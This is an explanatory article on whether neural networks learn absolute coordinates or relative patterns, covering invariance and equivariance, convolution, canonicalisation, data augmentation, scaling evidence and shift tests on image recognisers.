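# Spatial generalisation in neural networks: absolute coordinates or relative patterns

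## Absolute coordinates, relative patterns and symmetry

Spatial generalisation is the use of a learned pattern in places or orientations where the learner has not seen it before. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts using examples. Suppose a network learned a board game from records in which one pattern, an own disc beside an enemy disc, appeared only in the top-left corner. It is then shown the same two discs in the bottom-right corner. If it handles them correctly, it may have learned a rule about neighbouring discs, but if it doesn't, the rule it learned may have been about two particular squares and be useless anywhere else.

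Image recognisers, chess engines, game-playing agents and language models all learn from a limited sample of positions and directions and then have to handle others. This raises the same question for each of them, which is whether the network has learned absolute coordinates or relative patterns. Researchers usually investigate by shifting, turning or mirroring the input and seeing how the output changes. The test is useful but not conclusive, since a network can fail under rotation without depending on coordinates, or pass using only coordinates.

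### Transformations and symmetries

A *transformation* is a change to a whole input, such as a shift, a rotation or a reflection. It is a *symmetry of the task* if it leaves the correct answer unchanged or changes it in a known way. *Robust Canonicalization through Bootstrapped Data Re-Alignment* (2025) gives the example of an insect, which is still the same insect after being turned by 90°. Rotation is therefore a symmetry of the task of naming the species. If the task is to say which way the insect is facing, the same rotation changes the correct answer, but predictably, so it is a symmetry of that task too.

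Write x for the input, g for the transformation, gx for the transformed input and f for whatever the network computes. *Invariance* means that the output stays the same:

f(gx) = f(x)

A species recogniser should behave like this when someone turns the photograph. *Equivariance* means that the output transforms along with the input:

f(gx) = g f(x)

*Equivariant MuZero* (Deac, Weber and Papamakarios, 2023) uses a maze seen from above. If the correct move is down, the correct move in the same maze turned 90° clockwise is left. On the right-hand side of the formula, g acts on answers rather than pictures, so its action need not be geometric. For classification, *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) defines this action as a permutation of the possible labels, fixed for each transformation of the input. Invariance is the special case in which the permutation leaves every label unchanged.

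The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions of it that a group of transformations produces. In a mathematical group, applying any two transformations in turn has the same effect as a single transformation in the group, and each transformation has an inverse that undoes it. A square board has eight such symmetries: leaving it alone, three rotations and four reflections. Most positions therefore have an orbit of eight, and symmetrical positions have fewer. Each position belongs to only one orbit, which makes it possible to turn every input into one standard frame before any other processing, a step called *canonicalisation*. *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), on a game with 25 tiles, cut the number of states by a factor of roughly eight this way, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) counts positions of Othello on a 6×6 board the same way.

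As Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein recall in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025), Felix Klein proposed treating geometry as the study of invariants in his Erlangen Program, which predates computers. The programmer of an exhaustive game solver knows the eight symmetry transformations and writes them into the code, but a trained network accounts for them only if its design or training supplies them.

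### How a network receives spatial information

A convolutional network receives a picture or a board as a grid of numbers. It slides filters, which are small tables of weights (say, three by three), over the grid. At each patch, it multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Using the same weights at every patch is called *weight sharing*, and Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games*, accordingly describe learned filters as "fuzzy" versions of the board patterns that older game programs used. Shifting the picture shifts the map with it, so the filter is equivariant. If the network then adds up the whole map and keeps only the total, the result is invariant, meaning that it no longer depends on where the pattern lay. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in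 *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give a short proof of this for networks that never skip a patch. Networks in practical use do skip patches, and those for board games mostly end in layers with a separate weight for every square, so the guarantee seldom holds fully. It also doesn't cover rotation, because sliding a filter doesn't change its direction, such as when it has positive weights on its left side and negative ones on its right.

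A transformer, the design behind today's language models, receives its input as a list of tokens, such as fragments of words, patches of a picture, moves in a game or squares of a board. Its central operation, attention, combines information from all the tokens and does not by itself depend on their order. If the tokens are shuffled, the outputs are shuffled in the same way. This is why Deac and colleagues pair transformers with the group of permutations, and convolutional networks with the group of shifts. The transformer has to be given position separately, as a *position embedding*, which is a set of numbers supplied with each token to mark its place. In the simplest scheme, each place has its own embedding, which is learned in training, so a board of 64 squares has 64 embeddings. Before training, these embeddings do not encode that d4 and e4 are neighbours, or that the step from d4 to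 e4 is the same as the step from a1 to b1. The network has to learn these facts if they matter. Other schemes supply the distance between two tokens instead of the place of each. This builds in much more, but distance along a list is still different from distance on a board. If the squares are listed row by row, the square to the right is one step away in the list and the square below is eight.

### Three kinds of rule

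In a hypothetical task, a network is given a 5×5 board with columns a to e and rows 1 to 5, counted from the top. It must answer "yes" when an own disc and an enemy disc are direct neighbours, horizontally or vertically, and "no" otherwise. In every "yes" example in the training data, the own disc is on a1 and the enemy disc on b1. In the other examples, no two discs touch. The training data therefore contains neighbouring discs only in the top-left corner, and only with the own disc to the left of the enemy disc.

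Several rules fit these examples perfectly. A *coordinate-bound rule* names fixed squares: answer "yes" if there is an own disc on a1 and an enemy disc on b1. (In a network that predicts moves, such a rule might be "if A4 was just played and B4 is occupied".) An *oriented relative rule* applies anywhere on the board but in a fixed direction: answer "yes" if an enemy disc lies directly to the right of an own disc. An *orientation-free relative rule* applies anywhere and in any direction: answer "yes" if an own disc and an enemy disc are neighbours.

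A 5×5 board has 40 pairs of neighbouring squares, and each pair can hold the two discs in two ways, which makes 80 placements. The coordinate-bound rule covers one of them, the oriented relative rule 20 and the orientation-free rule all 80. Nothing in the training data favours the orientation-free rule. If the task had been "own disc to the left of an enemy disc", the same examples could have been used, but the oriented rule would have been correct and the orientation-free rule would have wrongly answered "yes" in 60 placements.

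A network could also cover all 80 with coordinate-bound rules, one for every place and direction. It could arrive at them through *data augmentation*, which is training on transformed copies of the data, if it learned each copy as a separate fact. The software of Soemers and colleagues shows how a list of such rules can be equivalent to a relative pattern. It stores a board pattern once, relative to an anchor square, with a single weight for all shifts, rotations and reflections. Before play begins, it expands the pattern into a long list of tests on particular squares, joined by "or". In one of their examples, on hexagonal cells, the pattern "this cell is empty and a neighbour holds a white stone" becomes six separate tests for a single anchor. The pattern and the list give the same result on every board. The tests in their software still share one weight, whereas a network that learned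 its 80 rules separately would share nothing between them but would give the same answers.

Each rule can be tested on four transformations of the training position. A shift of two columns and two rows puts the own disc on c3 and the enemy disc on d3. A 90° clockwise rotation puts them on e1 and e2, with the enemy disc below. A left–right reflection puts them on e1 and d1, with the enemy disc on the left. A top–bottom reflection puts them on a5 and b5, with the enemy disc still on the right.

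| Rule | Shift | 90° rotation | Left–right reflection | Top–bottom reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate-bound rule | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Oriented relative rule | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Orientation-free relative rule | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Full set of coordinate-bound rules | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The result for "reflection" depends on the axis, which is easy to overlook when a study reports only one reflection. Larger patterns, such as an L-shaped group, can also have a handedness that two discs lack. A network might recognise the L-shaped group in all four rotations and still miss its mirror image.

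### What a transformation test can show

A *transformation test* compares a system's answer to an input with its answer to a transformed copy, where the two correct answers correspond in a known way. The tester does not need to know either correct answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain the logic in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*: if the inputs are related in a certain way, the correct answers must also be related in a certain way. For example, a chess position and the same position turned by 180° have the same value under suitable conditions. An engine that rates one as winning and the other as level is therefore inconsistent and has made at least one mistake, though we cannot tell from the test on which board. Passing any number of these tests does not prove that an engine is consistent.

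However, failure under rotation does not by itself show that a model depends on absolute coordinates. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on chess positions and on the same positions after a half-turn. It concludes that a violation of this symmetry shows that the output depends on how the position is written down, and not only on the position. Barring noise, that follows. It also concludes that large differences indicate dependence on "coordinate patterns", but a model with oriented relative rules and no coordinates would fail a half-turn too, just as the rule "enemy disc to the right" fails once the enemy disc is on the left.

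A shift would separate the two explanations, because it breaks a single coordinate-bound rule but not an oriented relative one. Shifts are hard to use in board games, however, because moving the pieces towards one edge and away from another changes the best move in most games. Rotations and reflections map a square board onto itself, so in many games they preserve the correct answer exactly. This makes them the easiest transformations to justify on a board, but they are poor at telling coordinate-bound rules from oriented ones. A reflection that leaves the pattern's direction unchanged, like the top–bottom reflection in the table, helps somewhat. Shifts work properly for pictures of an object on a plain background.

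Passing everything in the table does not show that a network learned a relative rule, because the full set of coordinate-bound rules passes too. Azulay and Weiss distinguish two kinds of translation invariance. A *fully* translation invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and a shifted copy of it. Their example is a classifier that uses only the power spectrum of an image, which records how much coarse and fine variation the image contains but not where. A *partially* translation invariant system does the same only for patterns that were in its training set, or for similar ones. Their example is a support-vector machine trained on shifted copies, which classifies new inputs by comparing them with stored training examples. Shifting an unfamiliar pattern may still change its output.

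The 80 separate rules are invariant in the partial sense. If the network now learns a new pattern in the top-left corner, such as two own discs with a gap between them, none of the 80 rules helps it recognise that pattern in the other corners. A network that shares its weights across places would recognise it there without further training. Tests on patterns unlike those in training, or at places deliberately kept out of training, are therefore more informative than tests on familiar patterns. Azulay and Weiss took the sensitivity of image networks to one-pixel shifts as evidence that these networks are not fully invariant. Such networks may still be partially invariant, depending on what their training pictures looked like.

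Such a test is sound only if the correct answers for the original and transformed positions really correspond. Fluri and colleagues observe that the orientation of a chessboard matters only because pawns move in one direction and castling needs the king and rook on their original squares. They therefore generated positions without pawns or castling, so that rotating the board by quarter-turns or reflecting it does not change the position's value. Hu and colleagues also removed the pawns, but in 223 of their 500 pairs the original position still had castling rights that the rotated one could not have, so the two boards differ in their legal moves. These pairs stayed in the set because the chess engine Stockfish rated both boards within 80 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) of each other and gave them nearly the same chance of winning. The pairs are therefore close enough to equivalent for catching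 gross errors, but not small ones.

The transformed input must also stay readable. The models in the study by Hu and colleagues received positions in Forsyth–Edwards Notation, a line of text that lists the pieces row by row and uses digits for runs of empty squares. Turning the board by a half-turn reverses the order of the rows and the order within each row. It also left White's king on one of the two rows farthest from its home in 444 of the 500 rotated positions. Many answers then called the position illegal, often claiming that one side had more than one king, when each side had exactly one. If a model miscounts the kings, its failure is weak evidence about any rules it uses to judge positions. Shifting a picture can have side effects too. Azulay and Weiss moved a cropping window by one pixel, which swaps some border pixels for others. They also moved a whole picture against a black background,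 which loses nothing but looks unlike most photographs. Using several methods, as they did, helps to rule out these side effects as the cause of a result.

Some of the inconsistency may also be noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make its output repeatable. Fluri and colleagues measured this in another experiment, in which models forecast future events from questions in several wordings. They asked the identical question four times and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong inconsistencies between wordings. Hu and colleagues gave each position to each model only once. Noise probably doesn't explain most of what they saw, but one answer per board is not enough to measure its share.

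### Where position rightly matters

Sometimes the correct rule depends on place or direction, and a system that ignored them would perform worse. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a digit recogniser that was perfectly invariant under half-turns could not tell the two apart. If the only digits are 0, 1, 6, 8 and 9, the half-turn is still a symmetry of the task in the wider sense, because it swaps the labels 6 and 9 and leaves the other three unchanged. If 4 and 7 are added, it is no longer a symmetry, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit.

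Go and chess differ in a similar way. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, note that the rules of Go are the same all over the board and under every rotation and reflection. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used the rotations and reflections in two ways. It trained on all eight versions of each position, and during play it evaluated positions in a randomly chosen orientation. Its successor AlphaZero, which also had to play chess and shogi (Japanese chess), did neither. In chess, a pawn moves only forward, may advance two squares from the second rank but not from the third, and promotes on the eighth, so a purely relative rule for pawn moves would be wrong. Castling also differs between the two sides of the board. Even in Go, the sameness of the rules does not extend to whole positions. A lone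 stone has four neighbouring points in the middle of the board but only two in a corner, so a group is easier to capture if it is shifted to the edge.

Chess keeps one symmetry even with all its pieces on the board. If we reflect the position from top to bottom, swap the colours and castling rights, and give the move to the other side, White is in exactly the situation Black was in before. The correct evaluation therefore changes sign on the usual scale, where a positive number favours White. This is an example of equivariance, with g multiplying the answer by −1. Hu and colleagues use this symmetry as one of their tests.

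Othello falls between Go and chess. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board. A move must trap an unbroken straight line of enemy discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. This rule treats all squares and directions alike, so all eight symmetries of the board preserve it. Shifting a line of discs also preserves whether it makes a capture possible, as long as the line still fits on the board. However, a shift can change how good a move is. An opponent can never trap a disc in the corner, because no line runs past it on both sides, and *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) describes edge and corner patterns as known to be very important in the game.

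*Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation* (2014) includes a simple evaluation method that gives every square a fixed weight: 1 for a corner, −0.25 for each of the three squares that touch a corner, and small positive values elsewhere. The value of a position depends only on which squares each side holds, not on how the discs are arranged relative to one another, so the method relies entirely on absolute coordinates. Yet it passes every rotation and reflection test without an error, because the weights repeat symmetrically around the board. Shifting the whole board would reveal this dependence on coordinates, but no valid test could use a shift because it is not a symmetry of the task.

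A pattern can depend on position without using absolute coordinates. Soemers and colleagues let patterns include places that are off the board. For instance, a pattern may require the board to end on two adjoining sides of the anchor square, which makes that square a corner. The edge is then treated as another thing a disc can be next to, and one rule covers all four corners. This works less well in some other games. In Hex, each player tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides, so one direction is worth more to a player than the other, and a pattern that holds in one orientation may be wrong in another. Soemers and colleagues handle this by letting a pattern refer to the sides a player has to reach.

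Othello's starting position has only four of the board's eight symmetries, which affects how a network can be tested. The game begins with four discs in the centre, each colour on its own diagonal. The identity, the 180° rotation and the two diagonal reflections preserve this arrangement, but a quarter-turn or a reflection from left to right or top to bottom swaps the colours. Dark moves first and can play d3, c4, f5 or e6 (columns run from a to h, and rows from 1 to 8 starting at the top). The four preserved symmetries map any one of these moves to the other three. If a game that opens with d3 is rotated 90° clockwise, it opens with f4, which is illegal because it captures nothing. A board position from the middle of the game is still valid after this rotation, though unusual for a network that has only seen games from the standard start. But the rotated list of moves is illegal from the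 first move, so a network that reads games as lists of moves may be right to reject it.

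## What architecture and training can guarantee

Some network architectures guarantee a symmetry whatever values the weights take. In other networks, the symmetry depends on the training examples and is usually approximate. If the architecture guarantees that a network will pass a transformation test, passing is not evidence about what the network learned.

### Convolution and shifts

Take a picture x with the value x(p) at place p, and a filter w with the weight w(k) at offset k from its centre. The filter's map is

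(w∗x)(p) = Σₖ w(k) x(p + k)

Let S shift the picture by t, so that (Sx)(p) = x(p − t). Filtering the shifted picture gives

(w∗Sx)(p) = Σₖ w(k) x(p + k − t) = (w∗x)(p − t) = S(w∗x)(p)

Shifting the input before applying the filter gives the same result as shifting the output afterwards, so convolution is equivariant under shifts. The derivation works because w(k) does not depend on p, and it would fail if each place had its own filter. Steps that treat all places alike, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, are also equivariant, so a stack of these layers is too.

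Real networks depart from exact equivariance in several ways. Most image networks subsample their maps to save computation, for example by keeping only every second value. Suppose one row of a map reads 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps the first, third and fifth values, which are 0, 9, 0. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 and the network keeps 0, 0, 0, losing the peak. Maps of real photographs are smoother, so the loss is seldom total, but exact equivariance now holds only for shifts by an even number of pixels. After five such stages, it holds only for multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, or one shift in 1,024. This is one source of the sensitivity to one-pixel shifts that Azulay and Weiss measured.

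The derivation also assumes that x has a value everywhere. At the border, the filter reaches past the edge of the picture, and programmers usually fill the gap with zeros, which is called padding. A pattern at the edge can then produce different sums from the same pattern in the middle, and the zeros can carry information about position into later layers. Theorists often avoid the problem by letting the picture wrap around, although photographs and game boards don't. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, use wrapped pictures, so a digit that leaves on the right comes back on the left.

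In game networks, the most serious departure is often the final layer, which has a separate weight for every square. From a map z, it computes Σₚ a(p) z(p), where a(p) is the weight for place p. Shifting the map by t changes the sum to Σₚ a(p) z(p − t), which equals the original sum for every map only if all the weights are equal. Perin and Deny compared two ways of ending a network on handwritten digits shifted along one axis, leaving one shifted copy out of training. The network that averaged over all places at the end had zero error on the missing copy, to numerical precision, while the one with separate weights generalised poorly.

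Rotation already fails at the filter. Let R be a quarter-turn, with (Rx)(p) = x(R⁻¹p). Then

(w∗Rx)(p) = Σₖ w(k) x(R⁻¹p + R⁻¹k) = R(w′∗x)(p), where w′(j) = w(Rj)

If w′ is the filter w turned the opposite way to the picture, then filtering the turned picture with w gives the same result as filtering the original with w′ and then turning the map. The two filters are equal only if w looks the same after a quarter-turn, which ordinary training does not ensure. Convolution therefore supplies relative rules that depend on orientation. Perin and Deny prove that averaging over positions at the end does not in general remove this dependence.

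### Four routes to symmetry

Designers who know the symmetry in advance can extend *weight sharing* from shifts to the rest of the symmetry group, for instance by using every filter in all four orientations. *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (Carroll, 2020) gives a recipe for any type of layer. For left–right reflection, the network starts with two copies of the board. Each layer runs twice with the same weights, once on the two halves of its input (A, B) and once on their mirror images in the order (B, A). The second result is then mirrored back. Mirroring the input board swaps the two halves and mirrors each one at every layer. The network adds the halves at the end, so their order no longer matters and the output is the mirror image of the original output.

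Mirroring an output can take more than flipping an array, however. AlphaZero's chess network rates moves in a block of 8 × 8 × 73 numbers, one for each combination of starting square and kind of movement, such as "three squares north-east". Flipping the block from left to right changes the starting square but leaves the direction north-east, when it should become north-west. The action of g on the output therefore also has to swap each kind of movement with its mirror image.

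The guarantee is exact for all weights and all inputs. It requires more computation, because each layer in Carroll's recipe runs once per element of the group, or eight times for a square board. Narrower layers can offset this. In image segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to which object, Carroll matched the unmodified network with four to eight times fewer weights. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) describes a transformer that needs the same amount of computation whichever group is chosen. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it did best with the largest groups, although the task does not strictly have those symmetries. Sharing weights may therefore help even where the guarantee is not needed. However, training cannot correct the network if the designer builds in the wrong symmetry.

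*Averaging over the orbit* leaves the network f as it is. The program runs it on every transformed copy of the input and averages the outputs:

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σₕ f(hx)

Here h runs through the group G, which has |G| elements. For any g in the group,

F(gx) = (1/|G|) Σₕ f(hgx) = (1/|G|) Σₖ f(kx) = F(x)

because k = hg runs through the whole group exactly once as h does. If the output is a move, the program turns each answer back before averaging, and the result is equivariant. This too is an exact guarantee, at the price of |G| runs per input. AlphaGo Zero's randomly chosen orientation amounts to sampling one term of the sum, which is cheaper but invariant only on average. Nor does invariance mean correctness. If a network evaluates a position well in one orientation and badly in the other seven, the average will probably be bad in all eight.

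An older kind of Othello program also combines values from all eight orientations. An *n-tuple network* is a set of lookup tables, each tied to a few fixed squares. A table for two squares has nine entries, because each square can be empty, black or white, and the evaluation of a position is the sum of the entries that match it. The best player in *Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation* uses only pairs of neighbouring squares, including diagonal neighbours. The board has 210 such pairs, which would need 1,890 weights. But the program looks up each table under all eight symmetries, so 32 tables with 288 weights are enough. This small evaluator averaged 0.96 points per game, with a win counting one point and a draw half, against the table of fixed square weights described in the previous section. (Both players made a random move 10% of the time.)

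Like that table, the evaluator gives a position the same value in all eight orientations but still depends on coordinates. Two discs on the edge and the same two discs one row further in use different tables, so what the program learns about one pair has no effect on the other. If the tables were also shared across shifts, only two would remain, one for pairs side by side and one for diagonal pairs. The pattern features of Soemers and colleagues are shared across shifts, because each has a single weight for the whole board. Each feature describes the surroundings of a possible move, for example that the move completes a line of five or traps an enemy piece between two of the player's own.

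*Canonicalisation* replaces each input x with a standard version c(x) and needs only one run of the network. All members of an orbit share the same standard version, so f(c(gx)) = f(c(x)) for any f. On a board, c can compare the eight versions of a position and pick the first in some fixed order. The n-tuple players handle colour similarly. They learn only to play black. When playing white, they swap the colours of all the discs, choose the best move for black and play it as white. This did better than keeping the original colours and having white choose the position with the lowest value.

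The weak point is the choice of frame. One new disc can change which of the eight versions comes first, so consecutive positions of a game may reach the network in different orientations. For photographs turned by arbitrary angles, another network often has to estimate the frame, and it can make mistakes. Turning the whole input also doesn't help when only one object in a scene has turned. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) addresses a similar problem, where objects change size independently. Its learned canonicaliser gave more consistent results than training on rescaled copies, even when that training also penalised inconsistency.

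*Data augmentation* is the easiest method to set up, but it guarantees the least. It doesn't constrain the architecture or add computation when the trained network runs, though it may require much more training.

### Learning a symmetry from examples

A single network trained on transformed copies is generally only approximately equivariant, and mainly on inputs like those it was trained on. The guarantee is much stronger for ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks trained from different random starting weights. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that the average over all possible starting weights is exactly equivariant if the networks are infinitely wide and the training data includes every example under every transformation in a finite group. This holds throughout training and for inputs unlike any in the data, even if the individual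 networks are not equivariant.

The proof describes a very wide network by a *kernel*, a function that measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. In a fully connected network, the distribution of the random starting weights doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so the kernel stays the same when both inputs are rotated by the same amount. Rotating the test picture is then equivalent to rotating all the training pictures the other way. Rotating a fully augmented training set only changes the order of its examples, so the ensemble's average prediction stays the same. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the condition of infinite width and extends the result to continuous groups and randomly chosen transformations. This brings the theorem closer to practice, but it guarantees nothing about individual members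 of the ensemble, and an image recogniser or language model is usually a single network.

For single networks, the evidence is empirical. *SEIS* (2026) measured how well the internal layers of image networks preserve geometric information, and found an equivariance score of about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without. In small two-layer networks, *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) found that more training data brought the output closer to invariance, while more parameters made invariance harder to learn. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers trained with augmentation became more equivariant than convolutional networks, even though convolutional networks have shift symmetry built in.

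Augmentation requires somebody to know the symmetry and apply it to every example. Perin and Deny study a harder case, where only some objects appear in every orientation in the training data. They ask whether a network can learn from these that turning an object doesn't change what it is, and apply this to the others. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on handwritten digits rotated in steps of 45°. The training set included all eight orientations of every digit except one, such as 5, which never appeared upright. All three networks did nearly as well on new images in familiar orientations as on the training set, but much worse on the upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but smaller steps between the angles did.

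Their theory explains this for infinitely wide networks, whose training amounts to *kernel regression*: the network predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training examples. In the simplest case, there are two classes, each consisting of one image and its N rotations. The rotations of each image form a ring. Arrange the 2N points so that the classes alternate, with labels +1 and −1, and leave out one point. If similarity depends only on how many steps apart two points are, the table of similarities can be broken down into waves around the ring, each with a strength λ. The error at the missing point is then

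ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩

where λ_N is the strength of the fastest wave, which changes sign at every step just as the labels do, and ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ is the average of λ⁻¹ over all waves. The prediction is 1 − ε times the correct label, so the network chooses the right class if ε is below 1.

Kernels of this kind usually give neighbouring points similar labels, so they are poor at representing a wave that changes at every step. This makes λ_N small and ε large. The error falls if the two classes are far apart, or if the rotations are so closely spaced that the missing one lies near others of its class. Both remedies rely on similarity to nearby examples and make no use of the fact that other digits keep their identity when rotated. If the architecture is already invariant, all versions of an image are equally similar, some of the λ are zero, the denominator becomes infinite and the error vanishes. This happens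 for shifts in a network that averages over all positions. The same network also made remarkably few errors on rotated digits, though no theorem guarantees this. Perin and Deny suspect the reason is that small parts of a digit look alike in different orientations.

Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture lacks. This may be too strong, because their theory assumes infinite width and a kernel that stays fixed during training, whereas a real network's kernel can change quickly in the first few passes through the data. The theory also covers only one missing orientation and forces the two rings into a regular alternation that real digits do not have. The small networks they trained did behave roughly as the theory predicts, but they acknowledge that other datasets, deeper networks or different starting weights might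 give another result. A large model trained on billions of pictures is very different from these small networks, and it may have seen so many nearby orientations that it succeeds without having learned the symmetry.

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed kernel and shows that a learner whose kernel can change can discover a symmetry that nobody built in. The method repeatedly adjusts its measure of similarity to emphasise the input features that most affect the answer. The task was addition modulo 61, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 61. The answer stays the same if a and b swap places, or if a goes up by one and b goes down by one. After training on a random half of the 3,721 sums, the method solved all the others, and the features it had learned encoded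 elements of this symmetry group.

The kernel method failed when the training set was too symmetric. Tomàs and colleagues trained it on every sum a + b except the 61 in which a equals b, so swapping a and b left the training set unchanged. Accuracy on the missing sums was 0%. Removing one random sum from the training set raised test accuracy to 98% with one type of kernel, while another type needed 200 removals to reach 91%. Removing sums in swapped pairs, such as 3 + 8 together with 8 + 3, had no effect. This is odd because augmentation makes training sets symmetric on purpose. But the experiment used neither pictures nor a neural network, so it is weak evidence that image recognisers would fail in the same way.

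### The dispute over scale

If a network can learn symmetries from enough data and computation, building them in may be wasted effort. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the general argument in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that built-in knowledge helps for a while, but general methods overtake it as computation grows. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that networks with exact rotational symmetry need careful tuning and can be difficult to train at scale. AlphaFold 3, a prominent model of protein structure, doesn't build in this symmetry and relies on augmentation instead.

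Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested the argument on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The network had to predict the next moment of a scene from two earlier ones. Shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions are exact symmetries of this task, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene. Brehmer and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one of similar design, using between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At every budget, the equivariant network had about half the error. The error fell with computation C roughly as C^−0.268 for the ordinary transformer and C^−0.236 for the equivariant one. The uncertainty ranges of these exponents overlap, so the results are compatible with a constant advantage. On the fitted curves alone, the advantage shrinks slightly,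 from a factor of about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest.

The amount of data mattered separately. With 10¹⁸ operations and few distinct examples, the equivariant network performed far better than the ordinary transformer, but augmentation closed this gap when the transformer trained on the same data thousands of times. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network still performed better.

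Brehmer and colleagues are cautious about their result. They counted operations rather than training time, which could differ by a factor of ten between two networks with the same count. Their largest compute budget was a millionth of that of the largest language models of 2024. The ordinary transformer had no position embeddings, so it was exactly equivariant under permutations of its tokens. The experiment therefore compared more built-in symmetry with less, rather than with none.

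Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building in rotational symmetry grows with computation. Their networks predicted the energy of molecules and the forces on the atoms, after one pass through 34 million training examples. They compared a network without rotational symmetry with three that build it in by different methods. The more elaborate the built-in symmetry, the faster the error fell with computation, whether measured in operations or hours of training. Penalising asymmetric answers during training did not seem to bring the same benefit. Averaging over rotated inputs after training reduced the error only by a constant factor, and a few rotations gave most of the gain.

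The disagreement over exponents affects how much extra computation a model needs when symmetry is left out. If the exponents are equal, a fixed multiple of the computation makes up for the missing symmetry. Using the figures from Brehmer and colleagues, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error, though faster code for ordinary transformers might recover part of that. If the exponents differ, the multiple grows without limit.

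However, the networks that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh compared differ in more than symmetry, for example in how many atoms contribute to each step of the calculation. Within one family, using more detailed geometric quantities improved the exponent, even though every version was already equivariant. Some of the advantage may therefore come from a richer description of geometry rather than from symmetry. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* argues against a general rule of always or never building symmetry in, which seems right on this evidence.

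Both experiments also concern physical systems in which no orientation is special, whereas most objects in photographs are upright. A network can reach a low average error on photographs while handling inverted objects badly, so a scaling curve based on average error could miss much of the benefit of built-in rotational symmetry.

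## Image recognisers tested on shifted and rotated pictures

The theorems in the previous section concern idealised networks, and most of the experiments used small ones. Finished image recognisers have been trained on millions or billions of photographs, so researchers test them directly. Most of these tests use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Recognisers were fairly stable under small shifts but much less so under large rotations. Identifying which way a picture has been turned is a separate ability, and language models that accept pictures often fail at it.

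### Shifts of a few pixels

Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using four methods to shift or enlarge each picture by one pixel. In the first, they cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to fit the network's input and moved it diagonally by one pixel. This changed the label for 5% to 14% of the pictures in five of the networks. In the second, they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels along its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed the label for 11% to 29%. The third method filled the background with colours blended from the picture, and the fourth enlarged the picture from 100 pixels to 101. Across all the methods, the failure rate reached about 30%. They applied the same kind of shift to every picture and did not search for the one most likely to change the label.

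Subsampling explains why a one-pixel shift can matter, but not why the shrunken pictures did worse. Azulay and Weiss traced this to how photographers frame their subjects. Almost every picture of a Tibetan terrier in ImageNet, for example, is a close-up with the dog's face in the centre. They measured how closely each test picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. For the most typical pictures, the label almost never changed, while for the least typical it changed nearly 30% of the time, even with the cropping method used in training. The networks had therefore learned only partial invariance. Blurring the maps before subsampling helped somewhat, but the label still changed for about 15% of the shrunken pictures. A network with no subsampling was perfectly invariant and no less accurate, but they had the resources to train one only on very small pictures.

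Later designers built networks whose output provably stays the same under *cyclic* shifts, in which the picture wraps around at its edges. But when a camera turns slightly, a strip of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new strip enters on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this *realistic* shift by moving a 224×224-pixel window within a 256×256-pixel photograph. They used 1,000 pictures in which the object stayed inside the window throughout.

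They recorded two outcomes, whether a shift changed the label and whether it changed the picture's closest match among 1,300 other pictures of the same class. The closest match was the picture with the most similar representation, the list of numbers from which the network computes the label. A change of closest match counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which at least one of the allowed shifts changed the outcome.

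| Network | Accuracy | Label changes, 1 pixel | Nearest picture changes, 1 pixel | Label changes, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 14% | 54% | 30% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83% | 6% | 34% | 14% |
| OpenCLIP | 69% | 15% | 43% | 35% |
| DINOv2 | 84% | 7% | 38% | 16% |
| AFC | 75% | 3% | 10% | 12% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82% | 1% | 5% | 11% |

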